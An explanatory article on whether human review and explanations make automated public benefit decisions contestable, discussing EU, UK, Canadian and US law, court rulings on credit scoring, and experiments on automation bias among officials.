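# Human review and citizen explanations in automated public decisions: do they make challenge meaningful?

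## What are the human checks and explanations in an automated public decision?

An automated public decision is a decision about a person that a government agency's software makes or largely determines, using fixed rules or a predictive model. Agencies use this software to calculate or stop benefit payments, sort jobseekers into groups that get more or less help, and select claims for investigation. The software can get a case wrong, or it can work correctly from an incorrect record. Two safeguards, human review and explanation, are meant to catch these errors. In human review, an official examines the software's output and can change it. In an explanation, the agency tells the person how it reached the decision, in enough detail that the person can dispute it.

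Most of the software is fairly simple. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in social security*, social security agencies in its mostly wealthy member countries use AI for client support, back-office work and fraud detection, but predictive analytics are not yet common. Much of the rest of the software joins up records. The OECD notes elsewhere that agencies increasingly link their databases to assess eligibility and adjust payments automatically.

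Marta, an invented claimant, applies for a housing benefit with an income limit of 1,500 a month. She earns 1,300 and writes that on the form. That month her employer also paid her a one-off 600 and reported it to the wage register as monthly income. The agency takes its figures from the register, so her file shows 1,900 a month, and the software refuses the claim. The law is clear, the rule matches the law and the arithmetic is right. The only error is the register entry, which came from her employer and not the agency.

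### Rules and scores

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers systems ranging from software that applies a payment formula written in legislation to tools that make predictions. Some of the predictive tools use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from past cases. The difference between applying a formula and making a prediction matters to anyone who wants to challenge the result.

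Marta was refused because a fixed rule rejects anyone whose recorded income exceeds 1,500. Anyone who has the rule and her file can repeat the calculation (1,300 plus 600 is 1,900). To overturn the result, she has to show that one of the inputs is false.

Suppose the agency also runs a fraud model. Marta declared 1,300 and the register shows 1,900. In past cases a mismatch of that kind often went with a false declaration, so the model gives her a score of 0.3. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 claimants with that score have misreported something, and Marta is one of the 70 or so who have not. Correcting the wage record would lower her score, but an equally honest claimant with no wrong entry in the file could also score 0.3 and would have nothing to correct. That claimant can object to the model, or to what the agency does with a score of 0.3, but proof of their honesty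 does not make the score a mistake in the way that the register's 1,900 is.

### Software that decides and software that advises

The Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* defines a fully automated decision as one that no official reviews or approves before it takes effect. The centre limits full automation to tasks that need no case-by-case consideration, or where a person has already completed that consideration. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, similarly automates decisions only where the issues are "completely indisputable". These decisions include awards of child benefit and some changes to housing allowance, and Kela uses no machine learning for them.

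"Indisputable" is a harder test to apply than it sounds, because a figure from an official register counts as fact until someone disputes it, and Marta cannot dispute a figure she has never seen. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example almost identical to hers, in which a welfare system should recognise that income records conflict with declared income and pass the case to a person. The briefing also warns against assuming that systems will do this. Unless a designer has built in a way to hand over the case, the software will keep processing it.

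In decision support, software gives a recommendation or score, and an official formally makes the decision. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced such a tool in 2017. It classed people as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. A human review gate is the point at which an official must approve or change an output before it takes effect, and an override is a decision that departs from the output.

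Both arrangements can use either rules or scores. A fixed rule can produce only a recommendation, and a score above some threshold can open an investigation without human review. An official's signature does not prove that the official made the decision. According to TechDispatch, the process is in effect automated if officials accept an output mainly because a system produced it (automation bias, or undue deference despite contrary evidence), even if they are formally responsible for the decision.

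### Why agencies automate, and why officials keep some discretion

Agencies automate mostly for practical reasons. Kela expects to have less money and fewer qualified employees, and hopes for faster processing, savings and better fraud detection, according to *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme*, its account of its large systems reform. South Korea's workers' compensation agency automated 14 processes and saved an average of 26 minutes a claim, equal to the work of 41 full-time employees over a year, according to the development partnership eTrade for all, citing the International Labour Organization.

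The other attraction is consistency, since a formula gives two people with the same recorded facts the same answer, while two officials may not. But it also gives the same wrong answer to everyone whose record contains the same mistake. *Automated decision making* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. If Marta's employer uses payroll software that labels every one-off payment as monthly income, other people have probably been refused for the same reason.

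Officials stay involved partly because legislators want them to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that lawmakers grant discretion so that agencies can fit outcomes to a person's circumstances. Words such as "may", or standards such as "fit and proper person", indicate this discretion in a statute. A list of facts can't settle a discretionary decision, because the official has to decide how much weight each fact deserves. The Ombudsman therefore advises agencies not to automate these decisions until they have independent legal advice. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says more generally that the more human cognition a decision requires, the greater the risk in automating it. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* records that in August 2025 the Ombudsman published an investigation of automatic decisions that had cancelled people's income support without considering the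 jobseeker's circumstances.

Yet people distrust the same freedom. Suppose the housing law let officials disregard "exceptional" income. One official would leave out Marta's 600 and pay her, while a stricter or more tired colleague would count it. Another might give the benefit of the doubt only to claimants who seem respectable. Supporters of automation argue that software removes prejudice and mood from the decision. Critics reply that a model trained on officials' past decisions can reproduce their prejudices. That criticism applies much more to scores than to a fixed income limit, which isn't trained on past decisions. The limit's weakness is that it doesn't let anyone consider what the 600 was.

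### From wage record to appeal

Marta's case passes through several stages, and at each one somebody could catch the error. They would have to do something different each time.

Errors are easiest to correct before a decision is made. The Nomad Today reported that Kela began taking wage details for housing allowance from Finland's national incomes register in 2019. Claimants are spared from sending in pay slips, but they also no longer handle the evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies that link systems to agree early on what terms such as "income" mean in each database, and to consider letting people dispute data that comes from a third party. For Marta, that would mean seeing the 1,900 on a screen, with her employer's name beside it, while she could still object. Kela does something similar with student aid, where it may issue a proposed decision that becomes final unless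 the student asks for a review. A weakness of this design is that it treats students who don't respond as if they had agreed.

Next, the software applies the rule. Testing the rule would find no problem here, since the rule works. An extra automated check might find one by flagging any claim in which the declared and registered incomes differ by more than, say, 200, and holding it for an official.

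The next step is the review gate, if there is one. An official sees a recorded income of 1,900, a limit of 1,500 and a recommendation to refuse. A conscientious official could check that 1,900 is more than 1,500, confirm that the file shows 1,900, and approve the recommendation. That would still be rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without an examination that could have led to a different result. These checks could not have helped Marta because they don't test whether the 1,900 is correct. To find and fix the error, the official would have to open her application, notice the 1,300, ask for pay slips from other months and reclassify the 600.

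TechDispatch adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The system must allow intervention, here by letting the official change the income field. The official needs relevant information, here the pay slips, and the authority to depart from the recommendation. The official also needs fitting intentions, which in a benefits office means caring more about getting Marta's income right than about clearing the queue. Review is substantive when the reviewer has the power, information and time to change wrong outputs, and changes them more often than right ones.

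After the decision the agency sends a notice, the message that tells a person what it decided, why, and how to challenge it. This is often the only explanation Marta gets, though a web page, a chat or a conversation with an official can serve too. Its wording determines what she can do next:

- "We refused your claim because your income is too high." Marta may assume that she misunderstood the limit, and give up.
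- "Your monthly income of 1,900 is above the limit of 1,500." She can see that the figure is wrong, but not where it came from.
- "Your employer reported 1,900 for March. We counted all of it as monthly income." She knows which document to send and what to dispute.

A fourth version would be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Marta would be told that she would have qualified if her income had been 400 lower. This describes her file correctly but is nearly useless to her, since she does not need to earn less. It addresses recourse, meaning what a person can change to get a better decision in future. Marta needs contestability, the practical ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have the agency revoke it.

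The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks that a statement of reasons include the decision, findings on the important facts with an assessment of the evidence, why the agency reached this result and not another, the legal power behind it, and the routes of challenge. A printout of the outcome is not enough. The letter may leave out detailed calculations if the agency can supply them on request. This is sensible for a complicated formula but risky for Marta, whose whole case depends on one line of the calculation.

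She may also want to know whether a person looked at her claim. Kela states in its automated decisions that they are automatic. Under a legal change phased in from January 2026, Kela removes claims specialists' names from benefit decisions, so a claimant can no longer see from the letter which official handled the case. In Australia, the public often cannot find out whether an agency makes automated decisions at all. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* reports that, in a check of what agencies publish about their operations, 4 agencies disclosed automated decision-making, and reviewers could not establish whether another 17, or 74 per cent, used it.

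If Marta objects, the agency reconsiders its own decision in an internal review. The reviewer has to re-examine the recorded income and not just rerun the rule, because the rule will refuse an income of 1,900 every time. The reviewer also has to get the register corrected, or the same error may return at the next income check.

The last stage is an appeal to a tribunal or court independent of the agency. To help Marta, the tribunal must be able to examine the evidence about her wages and set the refusal aside. She must also have filed in time and found a way to pay the rent while she waited. Even if she wins completely, co-workers with the same mistake in their records stay refused unless the agency looks for them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to plan ahead for finding and correcting errors on that scale.

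### Three meanings of "meaningful"

Officials, lawyers and researchers all want human review and explanation to be "meaningful", but they use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that the result can change. It can mean that the person gets a hearing, in which someone responsible for the case listens to what she has to offer and takes it into account. It can also mean that the person accepts the process as fair.

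These often go together, but they need not. An official might spot the 600 and correct it before Marta hears anything, which changes the result without anyone having listened to her. A kind caseworker might listen for half an hour but have no power to change the income field. The worst case for anyone trying to judge a safeguard is a courteous, well-written letter that wrongly persuades Marta she is over the limit. She finds the process fair, does not appeal, and goes without a benefit she is entitled to.

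A hearing has value of its own because it treats the person as able to explain her own circumstances, and people may reasonably want one even where it would change nothing. But it is no substitute for correcting an error. TechDispatch defines meaningful oversight by its results, as involvement that improves the quality of decisions rather than a formality.

Much research measures the third meaning instead. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan approval process. The descriptions varied in whether they included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest, and in whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Explanations raised ratings of how fairly the process informed people, and a right to contest raised ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight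 affected either rating. Even when the process included an appeal, participants could rate it poorly for giving them a voice or influence over the outcome.

That is useful evidence about what people think of a process described to them. It cannot show whether the appeal would have found Marta's 600, since the participants had no wrong decision to overturn. Yurrita (2023) makes a related complaint in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves, when their effect on perceived fairness should be considered together with people's right to contest the decision.

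The imbalance has a practical reason. Researchers can collect ratings with only a questionnaire, but to find out whether a safeguard corrects errors, they have to know which decisions were wrong. That is easy in Marta's case only because she is invented. In real cases, someone would have to ask the employers about the pay slips.

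## What does the law require of human review and explanation?

Most of the legal rules on human review and explanation concern whether a person took part in the decision and what the agency told the claimant. Legislators have seldom defined good review by the errors it corrects, which are harder to check. In the European Union, most of these rules are in two statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any automated handling of personal data, including the use of a fixed income limit like the one in Marta's case. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, and its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses.

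### Article 22 and the official's signature

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not anybody complains. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the third. According to the Court, such a law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the result.

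Article 22 covers the refusal of Marta's claim because software alone made the decision and it left her without a benefit. Her country needs a law that permits the automatic refusal, and she can insist that an official look at the 600.

Suppose an official had rubber-stamped the refusal. The agency could argue that the decision was no longer "solely" automated and that Article 22 did not apply. If that argument succeeded, she would lose the article's safeguards. She could also lose the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", because the GDPR guarantees that information only for decisions under Article 22. The official's approval would have reduced her rights without correcting the wrong figure or changing the refusal. She could still ask to see and correct her data, and national law might give her an appeal.

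In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add that the law does not make clear how much human involvement is enough to take a decision out of Article 22. They also think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

### When is a score already a decision?

*OQ v Land Hessen* narrowed this gap. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the private German company that produced the disputed score. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.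 It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that calculating a score can itself be a decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also saw a loophole if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

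The ruling depends heavily on that finding about the banks, which the Court took from the referring court's description, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). Another court might find that lenders weigh the same score against other evidence, and reach the opposite result about the same software. The judgment also sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

Suppose the agency suspends payments whenever an official confirms a flag from the fraud model that gave Marta a score of 0.3. If officials confirm 97 of every 100 flags, the score seems to determine the outcome, even if officials are formally responsible for the decision. If they telephone the employers first and confirm only 60, the agency has a much better argument that its officials decide. To make her case, Marta needs to know how often officials override the model, but only the agency has that figure.

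She would face two further difficulties. An investigation that leaves her payments unchanged may not affect her significantly enough. And the SCHUFA case involved a scoring company and a separate lender, while an agency that runs its own model can explain both the score and the decision, so the loophole argument is weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly, so that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the software's output, even when the responsible person has full power to depart from it. That reading fits the Court's concern with what determines the outcome, but the judgment does not discuss an official who works for the same organisation that runs the model.

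### What an explanation has to convey

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent information that showed her credit as very good and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the company sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

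A second Austrian court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert said she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the account was true.

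In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions under Article 22, but the explanation it described is quite different from the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but the company must still provide an explanation when the process is complex. The Court reasoned that a person must understand the reasons for a decision before she can usefully contest it.

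The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to the counterfactual explanation that was useless to Marta. Such an explanation might satisfy a court and still leave out the one fact she needs, the source of the 1,900.

She can get that fact another way. The Court said that checking whether the data are correct falls under the general right of access to one's own data, not the right to an explanation. The GDPR also entitles her to any available information about where the agency got data that she did not supply. Together these rights should reveal both the 1,900 figure and the wage register. But she has to know to ask, and an agency normally has a month to reply, which may be longer than she has to file an appeal.

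The Court also limited the trade secret defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The ruling matters for agencies that buy their models from private suppliers.

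### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In Marta's case, a software company would be the provider and the benefits agency the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Providers must enable reviewers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification.

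The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, even if it only assists an official, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative". Marta's wage record would probably pass that test even though it is wrong, because wages are clearly relevant to a housing benefit.

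Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have for each case, though "support" could perhaps include time. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify similar gaps, including the lack of rules on how an organisation should arrange its oversight and how long oversight should last. They do consider the Act's AI literacy requirement a partial remedy for reviewers knowing too little to challenge a recommendation. The European Union has since amended the Act and weakened that requirement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

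Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets an affected person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

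An essay from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It could therefore help a claimant who may have no right to an explanation under Article 22 because an official signed the refusal.

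It would not help Marta with her original refusal. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and an income limit is such a rule. The fraud model is more likely to be covered, because the high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. But the agency might still argue that the model is not AI. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system meets the Act's definition, and many fraud models may be no more complex.

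A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it plays only a minor part, for example by checking an assessment a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers make this judgement about their own products, and that an official may defer even to a system meant only as support. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that a system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions for an exception, which narrows the loophole in benefit cases. Scoring Marta's honesty is profiling, though a tool that only sorts incoming letters may not be.

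### Who must reduce automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it assigns the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office. According to the psychological research they draw on, tiredness, workload, training and accountability all contribute to it. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but it cannot reduce an official's workload.

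Article 26, which binds the agency, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14 and hold deployers responsible for the causes of automation bias they control. By calling this reading plausible, they also concede that the text does not settle the matter. Without it, a provider might put a warning on the screen ("Remember that this score may be wrong") and consider its duty done, while the agency gives each official 90 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that minimal approach because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning does not meet that requirement if it changes nobody's behaviour.

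Proving a breach would be hard because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval cannot show that an official was biased rather than mistaken. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the conditions of review and the time stamps on decisions. The logs would help, but an agency that keeps them for only the six-month minimum may have deleted them before a slow appeal is heard.

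The other obstacle is that nobody can tell whether an official deferred too much to a system without knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which is unfair by the provider's own measure. A reviewer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such numbers. This obstacle is serious for predictions and contested standards, but much less so for Marta's income, which a pay slip can settle.

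Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about Article 14 could cause the opposite error by designing its system to encourage reviewers to reject outputs, including correct ones. They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI and also cover other biases. That would keep the standards up to date, but someone would still have to decide whether the software company or the agency pays for a lighter workload.

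### The dates that now apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

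Public agencies can have even longer to comply. If an agency puts a system into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the agency and the provider have until 2 August 2030. An agency that installs a fraud model in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before having to meet the Act's oversight rules.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the rule classifying benefits systems as high-risk is among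 the delayed provisions. An agency could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list, which already exists. The extra time for older systems also seems to apply to Article 86, since that extra time covers the whole regulation. For now, a claimant in the EU is safer relying on the GDPR.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

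Human oversight is a common requirement elsewhere too, and the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on it. The British, Canadian and American rules differ mainly in when they require a person to be involved.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long advised that a reviewer's part must be active, not token. Its guidance adds that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should consider all the input data and other relevant factors. The official who only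 compared Marta's 1,900 with the limit would not meet this standard.

British law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement less than EU law does. The British act drops the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and keeps strict limits only for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. The agency must still tell Marta about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards don't apply to minor decisions or to decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a British agency, like an EU one, can avoid them by showing that an official really took part.

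Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids part of this problem because it covers both rule-based software and predictive models, whether they assist officials or replace them. A federal department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the software may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision. If the questionnaire put Marta's benefit at level II, no official would have to see her file before the refusal.

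These rules would, however, give her a more useful explanation than any of the others. At every level but the lowest, a refusal must come with a plain-language account of the system's role, the data it used and their source, the criteria it applied, and the main factors behind the decision. That account should lead her to the wage register without a separate request. The directive exempts national security systems and systems still in testing, and as a federal policy it does not bind the provinces.

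In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum issued in April 2025, M-25-21, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing, staff training and suitable human oversight. Affected people should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

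The memorandum does not specify what a reviewer must examine. Its minimum practices include no general duty to explain individual decisions, although constitutional due process or the statute governing a benefit may require an explanation. Agencies can exempt pilot projects, and their chief AI officers can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or the states and counties that run much of American welfare. Marta would again gain little, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

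## Do people correct wrong algorithmic advice in experiments?

A right to human review helps people like Marta only if reviewers notice wrong outputs and change them. Researchers can test whether people do this in an experiment by writing wrong advice themselves and counting how many people follow it.

Experiments have mainly tested for two biases. Automation bias includes failing to look for evidence against the algorithm's advice as well as disregarding it. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Automation bias would leave few overrides in an agency's records, whereas selective adherence could leave many, with officials dismissing a fraud score of 0.3 for one claimant but acting on the same score for another with a foreign surname.

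Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, take three possible causes of automation bias from earlier research. People may believe that the machine's judgement is better than their own. They may accept a figure to save the effort of checking it. They may also feel less responsible because the system seems to be in charge, an effect known as a "moral buffer". Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected this buffer to make selective adherence worse, because a prejudiced official could use a neutral-looking number as an excuse. Most of the evidence for automation bias came from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable devices every day, so it was unclear whether officials would behave the same way.

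### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three online experiments in which participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. The first two experiments used members of the public, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. The third used civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies.

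Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers said that the score had proved 95 per cent accurate. They told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced it and the rest that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, and in some versions she had the best, so anyone who dropped her was following the score against the written evidence.

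The table gives the share of participants who did so.

| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

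An odds ratio of 1 means that the source of the score made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that people followed the algorithm more. In the first two experiments, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants.

The researchers found no extra deference to algorithms, but that does not show that people examine advice well. If 90 per cent of participants had followed the score whoever produced it, the odds ratio would still have been 1.

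The low percentages are more encouraging, but the task had no right answer, so nobody can say which teacher deserved to go. If the score was 95 per cent accurate, it may have been better evidence than a few sentences from human resources, and most participants may have overridden good advice. About four in five dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation, and they may simply have been deferring to the human resources officer.

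The task was also easier than Marta's case because participants saw the score and the contrary evidence side by side in a table, while Marta's reviewer would have to open her application to find the 1,300. The experiments tested whether people would weigh contrary evidence once they had it, but not whether they would look for it.

### The teacher with a Moroccan surname

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dropped the teacher when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one.

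This is fairly weak evidence of selective adherence. The odds ratio was 1.5, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.40, and was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. When they excluded people who had misread the task, the gap shrank to 9.5 versus 7 per cent and was no longer significant. People tend to hide prejudice in surveys, though, so an experiment like this may well understate it.

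Most of the gap came from participants who thought that human consultants had produced the score. Of these, 12.9 per cent dropped the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2 per cent dropped the one with the Dutch surname. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, so the result does not show that algorithms reduce selective adherence, but it does count against the prediction that they make it worse.

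Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dropping the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often (5.0 per cent) than the one with the Dutch surname (8.3 per cent). They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of a model that used nationality to assess risk.

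Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They doubt the alternative explanation that professional training protects officials from prejudice, because other researchers have found discrimination among trained officials. They also find it plausible that civil servants wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel linked to the government, but they think a sincere reaction to the scandal is more likely.

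Their explanation is reasonable but untested. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants did, which suggests that the scandal explains the distrust of algorithms. But that comparison doesn't show whether the scandal also explains the result for the teacher's surname. No civil servants took part before the scandal, so the third experiment differed from the earlier ones in both the kind of participant and the date. Nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

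### Advice that confirms what an official already thinks

Officials bring other beliefs to a recommendation besides stereotypes. In 2021, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing (*'Just like I thought'*). A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. In the robbery scenario, one location was near a motorway, and officers had said in earlier interviews that such robbers almost always escape by motorway.

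Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched this kind of professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated matching advice at about 5.3, and conflicting advice at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Overall, the explanations had no significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one. Officers were also more likely to follow advice they trusted.

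Selten and colleagues think it is good that officers can use their experience to reject a strange recommendation, but bad that they are unlikely to correct an error that fits their expectations. As in the teacher experiments, there was no right answer, so the results cannot show how often experience improved a decision. In Marta's case, an official who believes that claimants often understate their income would probably believe the register's figure of 1,900 and be suspicious of her figure of 1,300.

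### A fair system and a discriminatory one

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct a system they knew might discriminate. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well.

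The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers warned those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

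The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

People mostly ignored the advice, but it still changed whom they discriminated against. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. Despite the warning, people using the generic system discriminated against women, and Italian applicants also lost out.

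These professionals rejected much of the advice without singling out the discriminatory advice, so a low rate of agreement is poor evidence of good oversight. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Some of these findings probably carry over to public offices. The participants were experienced professionals with money at stake, and a warning about discrimination was not enough to make them correct for it. There is no obvious reason to expect officials to do much better after a similar warning. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Officials who work to an agency's targets may well feel the same.

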